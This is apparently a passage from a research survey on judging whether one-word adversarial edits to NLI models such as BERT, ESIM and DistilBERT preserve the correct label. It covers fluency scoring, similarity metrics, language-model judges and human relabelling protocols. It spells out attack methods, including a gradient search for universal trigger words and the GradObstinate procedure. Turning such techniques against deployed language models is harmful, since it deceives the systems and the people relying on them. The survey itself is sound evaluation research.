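The first step is to compare each edited sentence with its original using a language model that played no part in the attack. GPT-2 is a poor choice for judging GBDA or TextGrad because both attacks may already have used it. Newer models with public weights are easy to run. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested several on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. Qwen2.5-7B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 78.1% of pairs with common words and 77.5% of pairs with very rare ones, the smallest drop of any model they compared. A version ten times larger did no better. An error rate above 20% is too high for automatic rejection, but reviewers can use the model to choose which edits to examine more closely.

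The evaluator should compare the total negative log-likelihoods of the original and changed sentences, not their perplexities, so that a replacement can't score better just because it splits into more tokens. An increase of 6 in the total also means the same thing in a short hypothesis as in a long review. Both versions should have the same final punctuation.

Rare words need a further correction. White and Arase found that log-probability per word fell by an average of 2.58 between sentences with the most common words and those with the rarest, even though all of them were grammatical. Their pairs mostly share the same rare words, so the penalty largely cancels when they compare the two sentences. In an attack, the original and the edit differ in exactly the word that may be rare. The SLOR score, which *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) uses to rate fluency, deals with this by subtracting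 the log-probability that each token would have from its frequency alone:

SLOR(x) = (1/n) (log p(x) − Σᵢ log p_u(xᵢ)),

where p(x) is the probability that the language model gives to the whole text and p_u(xᵢ) is the token's overall frequency. A sentence about Tuvalu then isn't marked down just because the word is rarer than "France". If "settee" replaces "couch", adds 6 units and is 100 times rarer, its rarity accounts for log 100, or 4.6 units. Only 1.4 units remain as a sign of a poor fit.

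A general-purpose language model can also rate fluency, though it may be too lenient. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) asked three English teachers and an early-2023 version of ChatGPT "How natural and fluent is the text of the news title?", on a scale from 1 to 5. The teachers' average was 4.55 for unedited titles, 2.17 for TextFooler's edits and 3.01 for BAE's. ChatGPT gave 4.32, 2.12 and 3.71, which is the same order but overrates BAE. Newer models may be closer to human raters, and *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports sufficient agreement between people and a language-model judge on fluency. A grammar checker, like the one Morris and colleagues used to count added errors, is less informative. Dyrmishi and colleagues found errors in 17.7% of edited texts with such a tool, while participants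 who could see the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

The final check should therefore be with people. They should see the edited sentence without its premise or its original, mixed in with an equal number of unedited sentences, and answer three questions:

- How natural and fluent is this sentence, from 1 to 5?
- Did a person write it, or did a program change a word?
- If a program changed a word, which one?

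A sample of 100 edited and 100 unedited sentences, with three raters for each, is a reasonable minimum. It needs 60 people if each rates ten sentences. With 100 edits, the margin of error on the share that raters find suspicious is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 22 for a sample of 20. This is enough to tell whether raters find an attack's edits much more suspicious than unedited sentences. Ranking two attacks takes more data. If raters would suspect 50% of one attack's edits and 60% of the other's, the evaluator needs about 400 edits from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding raters for the same sentences makes each judgement more reliable but can't replace a larger sample.

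## Checking that the meaning and the correct label are unchanged

An edited sentence can read naturally and still need a different label. Replacing "dogs" with "cats" in "The dogs are outdoors" leaves a fluent sentence, but a premise about two dogs running through a field entails only the original. Running the attacked model can't show whether the correct label has changed, so many researchers rely on a score of how similar the original and edited texts are. These scores tend to stay high after any one-word edit, whether or not it changes the correct label.

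### Why similarity scores miss a changed word

BERTScore finds the best match for every token and averages the results, so unchanged words can hide a bad replacement. Suppose a hypothesis has ten tokens with equal weights. Nine of them match perfectly, and the best match for the replaced token has a similarity of only 0.5. Recall is then

(9 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.95.

In a 30-token premise, the same replacement would leave recall at about 0.98. The vectors of neighbouring words would also shift slightly. But a similarity of 0.5 is probably too low for words like "dogs" and "cats", which occur in similar sentences and so tend to have similar vectors.

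GBDA's version of BERTScore gives common words less weight, which makes the problem worse for NLI because common words such as "no", "not" and "all" often decide the label. If "no" has 2% of the total weight and its closest match in the altered sentence has a similarity of 0.5, recall falls by only 0.01. With λ_sim at 100, removing the negation then adds 1 to GBDA's objective, so the change still lowers the objective if it reduces the margin loss by more than 1.

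The same problem occurs in machine translation evaluation. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one seriously mistranslated sentiment word. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example that also scored 0.85, although "anger" had replaced "happiness". Both papers attribute this to antonyms appearing in similar contexts. Raw BERTScores are well above zero even for unrelated sentences, so a score of 0.85 means little without checking whether harmful edits score lower than harmless ones.

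Negation seems to have little effect on similarity scores. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), BERTScore and a sentence-embedding measure gave high scores despite the negation in a test on 20 equivalent and negated sentence pairs. In another experiment, scores fell after other kinds of alteration but stayed relatively high after negation. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of reconstructing language from brain recordings, found that a fixed output that ignored the recordings still scored fairly well. The paper therefore treats embedding similarity as only a rough sign of plausibility.

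Sentence-embedding similarity, which compares one vector per text, has much the same weakness. Two sentences that differ in one word usually get similar vectors, even if that word reverses the meaning. The cosine for the "happiness" example was 0.61, so a reversal does sometimes produce clearly different vectors, but evaluators can't rely on this.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on news stories that TextFooler had edited. In the original stories, they replaced one to ten of the words that TextFooler had changed, using one kind of replacement at a time. They compared the sentence embeddings of the text around each replacement, up to seven words on either side.

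Replacing words with antonyms lowered the average similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Replacing them with random common words generally left it above 0.8, while attacks typically set the minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower. The scores for different kinds of replacement overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the valid ones from the rest. Comparing whole texts instead of short windows raised the scores further.

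Chiang and Lee also tested the similarity of individual words, using embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They measured how well a similarity threshold could distinguish a synonym that fits the word's sense in context from each kind of bad replacement, with a score of 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for a random one.

| Bad replacement | Score |
|---|---|
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |
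| Synonym for a different sense | 0.627 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Antonym | 0.980 |

The threshold caught antonyms almost perfectly because the adjustment had pushed known antonyms apart. It may miss pairs such as "dogs" and "cats", which exclude each other under SNLI's same-event convention but aren't antonyms in WordNet. A higher threshold would also favour other forms of the same word, such as "walks" for "walked", over synonyms.

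### Judging four published flips

A score can't establish whether a label has changed, so someone has to read the sentence pair. Guo and colleagues give three examples of GBDA's successful attacks on MNLI and state that the edits preserve most of each sentence's meaning. The table also includes the Metropolis–Hastings edit of "mouth" to "home" on SNLI.

| Edit to the hypothesis | Original label | New prediction | Correct label after the edit |
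|---|---|---|---|
| worry → hell | entailment | neutral (95%) | probably neutral |
| camel → animal | contradiction | entailment (51%) | contradiction or neutral |
| no → varying | contradiction | entailment (86%) | entailment or neutral |
| mouth → home | entailment | neutral | neutral |

One edit changes "worry" to "hell". In the premise, a man finds himself "thinking in circles of worry" and pulls himself back to his problem. The edited hypothesis says he "got lost in loops of hell" but snapped himself back. This is probably no longer an entailment, because an entailed hypothesis has to be true whenever the premise is, and a man can worry without being in torment. Still, some careful readers would choose entailment, since nobody would take "hell" literally and both sentences describe the same episode. The model's changed prediction is therefore weak evidence of an error.

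The premise is "You're the Desert Ghost", and the substitution changes the hypothesis from "You're a living desert camel" to "You're a living desert animal". If the Desert Ghost is a person with a nickname, calling him a desert animal seems as wrong as calling him a camel, and the pair is still a contradiction. But "animal" is more general than "camel", and making a hypothesis more general can remove a contradiction. People are biologically animals, and the name could belong to a horse, so a reader could reasonably label the pair neutral.

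Entailment is much harder to defend, since nothing in the premise establishes that the Desert Ghost is a living animal, so the model's new answer is probably wrong on either reading. This is a valid attack example, as defined here, only if the pair is still a contradiction. It is the best candidate of the four, although the model's confidence in its new answer was only 51%.

In the pesticide pair discussed earlier, the premise is that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values. Replacing "no" with "varying" in the hypothesis's phrase "no assigned value" removes the negation that made it contradict the premise. If the values differ between pesticides, as the plural suggests, the edited hypothesis follows from the premise and the model's new answer is right.

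Even if "varying assigned value" means that there is no single fixed value, it doesn't conflict with a premise about official limits, because several limits can vary and still be official. A better defense of the attack would be that the premise never states that the values vary, which would make the pair neutral and the model's answer wrong. But the correct label would still have changed, so this isn't a valid attack example.

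**"Mouth" to "home".** The premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth but doesn't specify where he is, so "home" makes the pair neutral. The premise fits a man on a stage far from home as well as one singing in his living room, so entailment would require a guess about the scene.

Zhang and colleagues use this example to show that their attack can change a sentence's meaning by replacing words with irrelevant ones. The genetic attack changed the same hypothesis to "a masculine has a device near his mouth". This is bad English, but a reader can still tell that the premise entails it, so the model was wrong to label it neutral.

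Three volunteers checked 40 film reviews that all the attacks in the Metropolis–Hastings study had edited successfully, and judged that 96.7% of the gradient version's edits kept the correct label. Zhang and colleagues had forbidden any change to sentiment words or negations in the reviews, the words most likely to decide a review's label. They had no comparable rule for SNLI, so the figure doesn't carry over to that dataset.

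### Stricter rules and fewer successes

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the four constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap and suspicion, tested whether two synonym attacks preserved meaning. They sampled successful attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews and showed crowd workers each original next to its edited version, with the differences highlighted. Ten workers rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

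Morris and colleagues required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. In a separate test on short film reviews, people could tell whether TextFooler had altered a text 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

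TFAdjusted uses TextFooler's search method with stricter rules. It raises the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between sentence embeddings, and rejects any edit that adds an error according to the grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets, but the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

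Morris and colleagues also ran TFAdjusted on a BERT model fine-tuned for NLI, but nobody rated the edited pairs. They repeated the attack, leaving out one new rule at a time.

| Rules | SNLI success | MNLI success |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original rules | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| All the stricter rules | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Without the grammar check | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Without the sentence-similarity rule | 31.2% | 44.4% |
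| Without the word-similarity rule | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The word-similarity rule made by far the most difference. The results don't show that only 7% of SNLI pairs have a valid attack example, because the thresholds came from judgements about reviews and word pairs, not entailment. They reject harmless edits, such as "couch" to "bench" in the example about the dogs. They may also accept edits that change the label, since a sentence-embedding threshold is a poor test for antonyms and other reversals. TFAdjusted is therefore better evidence that most of TextFooler's successes relied on loose synonyms than of how many pairs have a valid attack example.

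The grammar results also need some caution because the checker misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news sentences in which the same checker found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, but the checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors. They noticed that TFAdjusted often replaces a verb with another form of the same verb, a change that passes the similarity rules and that the grammar checker often misses.

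They also measured how often PWWS makes mistakes like replacing "dogs" with "frankfurters". PWWS is an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet without checking that they match the sense in which the word is used. They examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news stories. About 20% of the replacements (5,398) were synonyms for the right sense, about 75% were synonyms for a different sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the original word.

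A program identified the sense of each word, and such programs make mistakes, so the true share of suitable synonyms could be somewhat higher. But other candidate sources did no better. In lists of 30 candidates, the adjusted word embeddings supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense. BERT supplied 0.08 with the original word hidden and 0.14 with it visible. More than 27 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

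Neither the meaning ratings from Morris and colleagues nor these counts from Chiang and Lee come from NLI data. In NLI, a replacement word can preserve the label even if it is outside WordNet's synonym list, and sometimes even if it is not a good synonym. The counts show that "synonym substitution" is a misleading name for these attacks, but finding out how many flips are valid requires relabeling the edited pairs.

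### What survives human review

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected such labels for several language tasks, including MNLI. They attacked three models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models) using 1,000 MNLI pairs from each of the matched and mismatched sets. They then applied two kinds of filter to the resulting examples.

Wang and colleagues first filtered their examples automatically. An example made for one model had to fool the other two as well, and a word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. Crowd workers who had labelled at least 17 of 20 practice examples correctly then checked the remaining examples. Five workers labelled each edited pair, and the pair was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label.

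The table gives the success rates on MNLI for five attacks that alter words. TextBugger mainly adds misspellings. CompAttack, a white-box attack, combines misspellings with replacement words from several sources. SememePSO is the attack called PSO above.

| Attack | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 69.35% | 8.94% |
| SememePSO | 78.45% | 3.48% |
| CompAttack | 68.58% | 3.11% |
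| BERT-Attack | 65.02% | 2.58% |
| TextFooler | 61.50% | 1.55% |
| Average, including three sentence-level attacks | 65.51% | 3.77% |

On average, the filters removed 93.38% of each attack's successes on MNLI, but some of the removed examples may have been valid. Between 60% and 80% of examples failed the automatic filters, which can reject an example for fooling only one model or for changing two words in ten, and neither makes it invalid. This breakdown doesn't match the abstract, where Wang and colleagues state that around 90% of the generated examples, across all tasks, either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators.

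Across all the tasks, 30% to 40% of the examples that reached the annotators failed because too few people agreed on a label, and 20% to 30% failed because the agreed label had changed. If the automatic filters were about as strict for MNLI, the annotators accepted only about 15% to 30% of the MNLI examples they saw. This rough estimate is the most relevant one here, and it suggests that most flips on MNLI are either invalid or too ambiguous to count.

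Much of the problem was that people disagreed about the labels. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For MNLI, kappa was 0.33 before filtering and 0.67 afterwards. Some increase was inevitable, because filtering removed the pairs on which people disagreed. But 0.33 is low for a task with three labels, so many edited pairs evidently had no clear correct label.

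Some one-word flips are valid, however. In one MNLI example that passed the filters, a woman flings back the left side of her coat and exposes a badge, and the hypothesis is that her coat was long enough to cover her knees. BERT-Attack replaced "coat" with "sleeve" in the premise, and the prediction changed from neutral to contradiction. Neither version of the premise specifies the coat's length, so the correct label is still neutral.

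In another example, a white-box attack called T3 changed "has" to "had" in a premise saying that Jobs never really let an idea go. The hypothesis, that Jobs never held onto an idea for long, still contradicts the premise, but the models predicted entailment. Both edits leave the correct label unchanged under an ordinary reading of the sentence.

### Asking the attacked model whether two sentences are equivalent

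Human labels take time and money, so some researchers have looked for an automatic test that is closer to the task than a similarity score. An NLI model can be used to check whether the original and altered hypotheses entail each other. If they do, they are logically equivalent, and replacing one with the other can't change the correct label.

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, applied this test using the NLI model they were examining. They took pairs that the model had labelled correctly and used a language model, Flan-T5-XL, to rephrase each hypothesis. They kept a variant only if the NLI model predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. After collecting five variants per hypothesis, they paired each one with the premise and checked whether the prediction had changed.

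They did this for six models fine-tuned on MNLI. On MNLI, at least one of the five variants changed the prediction for an average of 12.92% of the pairs. On SNLI and ANLI, a harder dataset written to fool NLI models, the average was 23.71%. These figures are shares of the pairs that each model had labeled correctly, although Arakelyan and colleagues describe them as losses of performance. The six models averaged about 90% accuracy on MNLI, so counting a pair as wrong when any variant changes the prediction would lower their average accuracy to about 78%.

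They also report that more than half of the changed predictions switched to the opposite label. This is misleading, because their calculation counts every change from neutral as a switch to an opposite. Variants changed the prediction for 13.41% of MNLI entailment pairs, but changed it to contradiction for only 2.78%. Most of the errors on these pairs were therefore changes to neutral.

One objection is that the method is circular, because it uses an NLI model to check which sentences are equivalent when NLI models may themselves be unreliable. The model could wrongly accept a variant with a different meaning, and the changed prediction would then be correct but counted as an error. It could also wrongly reject good paraphrases, possibly including those that would have exposed a real error.

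The first half of this objection has a good reply. If the model predicts that two hypotheses entail each other but gives them different labels with the same premise, at least one of its predictions is wrong, either about equivalence or about the premise. The test therefore shows that the model is inconsistent, but not which predictions are wrong.

Arakelyan and colleagues also had two annotators check 100 randomly chosen pairs of original and rephrased hypotheses, and 99% were equivalent. This is reassuring but not decisive, because each hypothesis had five variants, so an error rate of 1% would mean that about 5% of hypotheses had at least one faulty variant. In the worst case, where every faulty variant changed the prediction, they would account for more than a third of the 12.92%. An evaluator could rule this out by checking only the variants that caused a change.

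For word substitutions, the evaluator can avoid some of the circularity by using a different NLI model for the equivalence test, preferably one from another family, since related models often make the same mistakes. If that model judged the examples correctly, the test would reject changing "no" to "varying" and "mouth" to "home". But it would also reject changing "camel" to "animal", the strongest of the four published flips, because not every animal is a camel. Mutual entailment is sufficient but not necessary for keeping the label, so the test is better for collecting safe examples than for counting valid flips.

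### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can label the whole edited pair, so this check doesn't require the original and edited hypotheses to be equivalent. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) adopted a language-model judge partly because embedding scores handle negation badly. The same reasoning applies to NLI, where a judge that handles negation well would catch many of the worst edits.

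Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge word substitutions in film reviews, service reviews and news stories. Their paper, *LBA*, presents an attack of the same name that needs only the target model's predicted label. They asked GPT-4o to classify each edited text and calculated how often its answer matched the original label. They also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood the text.

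On short film reviews, GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.5% of unedited texts but only 66.2% of LBA's edits. The four competing attacks scored between 60.6% and 66.1%. By this measure, about a third of successful edits may have changed the review's sentiment or made it unclear. On long film reviews, GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.9% of LBA's edits, close to the 93.3% for unedited texts. GPT-4o reported fully understanding 68% of LBA's long reviews and 38% of the short ones. NLI hypotheses are even shorter, so the results on short reviews are probably more relevant to NLI.

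Ten volunteers also labelled 50 of LBA's edits from each film dataset. They chose the original label for 70.4% of the short reviews and 90.6% of the long ones, which is close to GPT-4o's results. However, the volunteers and GPT-4o labelled different sets of texts, because the volunteers saw edits from a version of the attack that could query the target more often. Similar averages also don't show that GPT-4o and the volunteers agreed about individual reviews, and an evaluator needs that agreement to remove invalid examples.

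Even an accurate judge can accept many invalid examples. Suppose an attack flips 100 pairs, of which 30 are valid, and the judge decides correctly 90% of the time. It accepts 27 of the valid flips, but also 7 of the 70 invalid ones, so about a fifth of the accepted examples are wrong. This fraction rises as the share of valid flips falls, and the results from Adversarial GLUE suggest that the share can be low.

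An NLI judge also has to answer the same kind of question that the attacked model got wrong. Models stronger than GPT-4o are now available and should make fewer mistakes, but a judge may still share some of the target's weaknesses or follow a different convention about whether the two sentences describe the same event. The evaluator should state the convention in the prompt, run the judge several times on each pair, and hide the original pair and the target's prediction from the judge.

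The judge should also be tested on pairs with known labels. Unedited test pairs are not enough, because a judge that ignored small edits would do well on them. The pairs that crowd workers revised for Kaushik and colleagues are more useful, since a small revision changes the correct label of each one. If the judge does well on both kinds, it can sort flips for human review, where people check every flip it accepts and a sample of those it rejects.

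### Relabelling the edited pairs

The most direct check is to have people label the edited pairs as if they were new. Raters shouldn't see the original label, because it would encourage them to look for reasons to keep it. They also shouldn't be asked whether the original and edited versions are similar. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

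A suitable procedure has these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the flips, or use all of them if there are few. Don't select the most convincing ones.
2. Mix the edited pairs with the same number of original pairs, and don't show any rater both versions of a pair.
3. Explain the three labels and the same-event convention, and have raters label practice pairs with known answers before they start.
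4. Ask five raters to label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, with a fourth option for pairs that make no sense.
5. Accept a label only if at least four of the five raters choose it.
6. Compare the accepted label of the edited pair with that of the original pair and with the model's prediction.

The raters also need to label the original pairs, because SNLI and MNLI annotators often disagreed about the labels. If the raters can't agree on a label for an original pair, or choose a different one from the dataset's, the evaluator should exclude that pair, since it isn't clear that the model's original prediction was correct.

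Requiring four votes instead of a simple majority makes raters less likely to confirm the original label by chance. If five raters guessed at random among three labels, at least three would choose the original label 21% of the time, but at least four would do so only 4.5% of the time. The stricter rule leaves more pairs undecided, but pairs that careful readers disagree about are poor evidence against a model.

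Each flip then belongs to one of four groups. It is *valid* if the raters keep the original label, and a *correct change* if they choose the model's new label. If they choose the third label, the correct label has changed but the model is still wrong. These flips are worth reporting separately because they are model errors, even though they aren't valid attack examples. The "camel" edit would be one of them if raters settled on neutral. The remaining flips are *undecided*.

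Suppose an attack flips 350 of 500 correct predictions, a success rate of 70%. The evaluator draws 200 of the flips, and the raters agree on the labels of all the original pairs. The results might look like this:

| Result | Flips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 60 | 30% |
| Correct change | 70 | 35% |
| Changed to the third label | 15 | 7.5% |
| Undecided | 55 | 27.5% |

The valid success rate is 70% × 30%, or 21%. With 200 flips in the sample, the margin of error on the 30% is about six percentage points, so the valid success rate is probably between 17% and 25%. Reporting only the 70% would overstate the valid success rate by a factor of more than three.

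Most attacks stop at the first flip they find, so the 21% also doesn't measure the share of pairs that have a valid attack example. An evaluator can measure that share by testing every candidate, as described earlier, and having raters label each pair's flips until they find a valid one or have labeled them all.

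## Why single words sway entailment models, and what training changes

A single word can change an entailment model's answer partly because of the training data. Some words in SNLI and MNLI occur mostly in hypotheses with one label, so a model can score well by learning which label goes with which word. Training can make a model less sensitive to single words, but it can also teach the model to ignore words that should change its answer.

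### Words that give away the label

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on hypotheses without their premises. FastText uses only the words of a sentence and pairs of neighbouring words. It chose the correct label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, 53.9% of MNLI's matched pairs and 52.3% of its mismatched pairs. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

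To find out which words carry this information, they calculated each word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))].

PMI is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as chance predicts. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 800 of the 1,000 hypotheses containing "sleeping" are, the PMI between "sleeping" and contradiction is log(0.8 ÷ 0.333), or about 0.88. A word that appears in only ten hypotheses, eight of them contradictions, would have the same PMI on much weaker evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which would lower the PMI to about 0.73 for "sleeping" and about 0.04 for the rarer word.

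| Label | Words tied to it | How workers probably came to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some | replaced a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, because | added a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | denied the premise or described something incompatible |

The instructions may have given workers some of these habits. Every SNLI worker saw an example about dogs in which the entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors" and the neutral one added "to catch a stick". "Cat" probably became a sign of contradiction because so many of the photographs show dogs.

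This shows that hypotheses in the data often give away the label, but a model that is also given the premise might not rely on such clues. The labels aren't wrong, because most captions describe somebody doing something, so a hypothesis that begins with "nobody" usually contradicts its premise.

To look for an effect on models, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones in SNLI, and 86.2% and 59.3% in matched MNLI. A model that relied on the same clues would show this pattern, but hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, such as ambiguous labels. ESIM must also have used the premise at least some of the time to get 71.3% of the hard SNLI pairs right, since their hypotheses had led fastText to the wrong label.

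Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in pairs written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses seem to share patterns that differ from those in the crowd workers' hypotheses.

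### One word for every hypothesis

A more direct way to test whether a model relies on a word is to add that word and leave everything else alone. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to look for a single word that would change a model's prediction on almost any SNLI pair when placed in front of the hypothesis. This is an insertion and not a substitution, but the search uses HotFlip's estimate:

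1. Put "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of pairs with the same label.
2. Choose a target label, and average the gradient of its loss at the added word over the whole batch.
3. Rank the vocabulary by HotFlip's estimate and test the 40 top-ranked words on the batch.
4. Keep the word that gives the lowest loss, and repeat with another batch.

The search used the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), on SNLI's development set. The table gives accuracy on the test set. The last column is for a version of DA that uses ELMo, which produces word vectors that depend on context. This version was not used in the search.

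| Original label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| | sad | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| | championship | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

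With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, DA predicted contradiction for 99.4% of the entailment pairs and 91.5% of the neutral ones. The premise had almost no effect on these predictions, which is much stronger evidence about the model than the split into easy and hard pairs.

It is less clear how many of the new predictions are errors, because Wallace and colleagues measured accuracy against the original labels. Adding a word can change the correct label, just as replacing one can. A premise that entails "People are walking" will usually be neutral towards "Sad people are walking", because it doesn't establish that the people are sad. DA predicted neutral for 94.2% of entailment pairs with "sad" added, and many of those predictions may be right. "Championship There are animals outdoors" has no obvious meaning, so it has no clear correct label.

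Most of these words ranked in the top few per cent of SNLI's vocabulary by PMI with the target label, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. However, "adoptive", one of the words that pushed predictions towards neutral, was only at the 27th percentile. Wallace and colleagues also tried words chosen for their very high PMI with contradiction, without using gradients. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8% respectively. An attacker with the training data could therefore find an effective word by counting how often words appear with each label.

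An attacker may not need gradients, even without the data. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the attack on SNLI and compared it with simpler searches. The gradient search found "mars", which reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.1%. Sampling random words and keeping the one that did best on the model's loss produced "sisters", which reduced it to 0.6%. Even "spaghetti", which they picked by hand, reduced it to 19.6%. Almost any out-of-place word seems able to break an entailment prediction, so a successful attack is weak evidence that the search was good.

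Predictions on contradiction pairs are harder to change. Wallace and colleagues' five most effective words lowered accuracy on these pairs by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. They suspect that models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, and no fixed word can increase the overlap with every premise. Gururangan and colleagues' counts support this explanation, since 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. An attacker who edits one pair at a time can copy a word from the premise into the hypothesis, although that may make the hypothesis true.

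ESIM and DA are older than BERT, so the figures in the table don't apply to newer models. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when people revised the premises, which suggests that it also relies on the hypothesis, though probably less completely than ESIM and DA do.

### Replacements that leave the prediction unchanged

If a model relies heavily on a few words, it may pay too little attention to the rest. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023) introduced GradObstinate, which searches for this kind of overstability. Where HotFlip looks for a word that changes the prediction, GradObstinate looks for one that changes the meaning and keeps the prediction the same. It has five steps:

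1. Find the word in the hypothesis that contributes most to the prediction. The method for this, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
2. Write that word as a one-hot vector and add random noise between −1 and 1 to every entry, so that every item in the vocabulary has some weight.
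3. Run the model on this mixture and measure how far its output is from the original output. Use the gradient to adjust the noise so that the difference shrinks.
4. Stop when the prediction matches the original one, or after 1,000 rounds. Take the vocabulary item with the largest entry as the new word.
5. Discard the result if WordNet lists the new word as a synonym, or if GPT-2 answers yes to the question "Are the following sentences semantically similar?"

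The target on SNLI was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. GradObstinate succeeded on 95.1% of the test pairs, while replacing the same words with antonyms succeeded on 24.1%. (A second table gives 94.5% for GradObstinate.)

The gap is less impressive than it looks because an attack counted as successful if any of ten restarts kept the prediction. If a random word kept it 26% of the time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.74¹⁰ of the pairs, which is also 95.1%. Comparing GradObstinate with ten random words per pair would show how much the gradients contribute.

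The antonym attack is also a weak comparison here, because it could change only the most important word, which often has no antonym, as with "yoga" or "snow". When Chen and colleagues let an antonym attack choose among the words of both sentences, it left BERT's prediction unchanged on 69.9% of SNLI pairs, excluding neutral pairs, whose label an antonym may not change.

A more basic problem is that many of GradObstinate's replacements are nonsense. Its best-known example turns "The women are doing yoga" into "The women are doing burg". DistilBERT kept its prediction in 162 (70%) of the 231 SNLI pairs where "burg" replaced "yoga", and in 96% of the nearly 48,000 pairs where "async" replaced "people". The correct label for a hypothesis about "doing burg" is unclear, so it is also unclear whether the model should have changed its prediction.

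In some examples the original label is plainly still correct after the substitution. One premise describes an Asian man aiming a gun at high altitude, and the hypothesis is that an Asian man is surfing. GradObstinate replaced "Asian" with "pi", but the correct label is still contradiction because the man isn't surfing. A neutral pair will usually stay neutral when a meaningless word is substituted. Entailments are therefore the most informative cases, since a premise can't establish a claim that has no meaning.

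GPT-2 can't distinguish these cases because it only had to judge whether two sentences are similar. Similarity doesn't determine the label, as the example about the weather and outdoor activities shows.

The attack is more convincing when it replaces most of the sentence. From the premise "Four young girls playing in the water", DistilBERT predicted that the hypothesis "Four girls are swimming" followed. It made the same prediction for "devices Additional Game groundwork", which no reader would accept as an entailment. GradObstinate still succeeded on 59.3% of test pairs when it replaced ten words, which is more than most SNLI hypotheses contain. But that figure again includes pairs that were originally neutral or contradictory. A classifier with only three labels also can't reject gibberish, whereas in a small test with altered questions, ChatGPT sometimes replied that it couldn't understand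 them.

### Training against cues and attacks

Removing the pairs whose hypotheses give away the label is one possible remedy, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that it can create new clues. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, and a model can learn that pattern instead. They suggest balancing such words across the labels.

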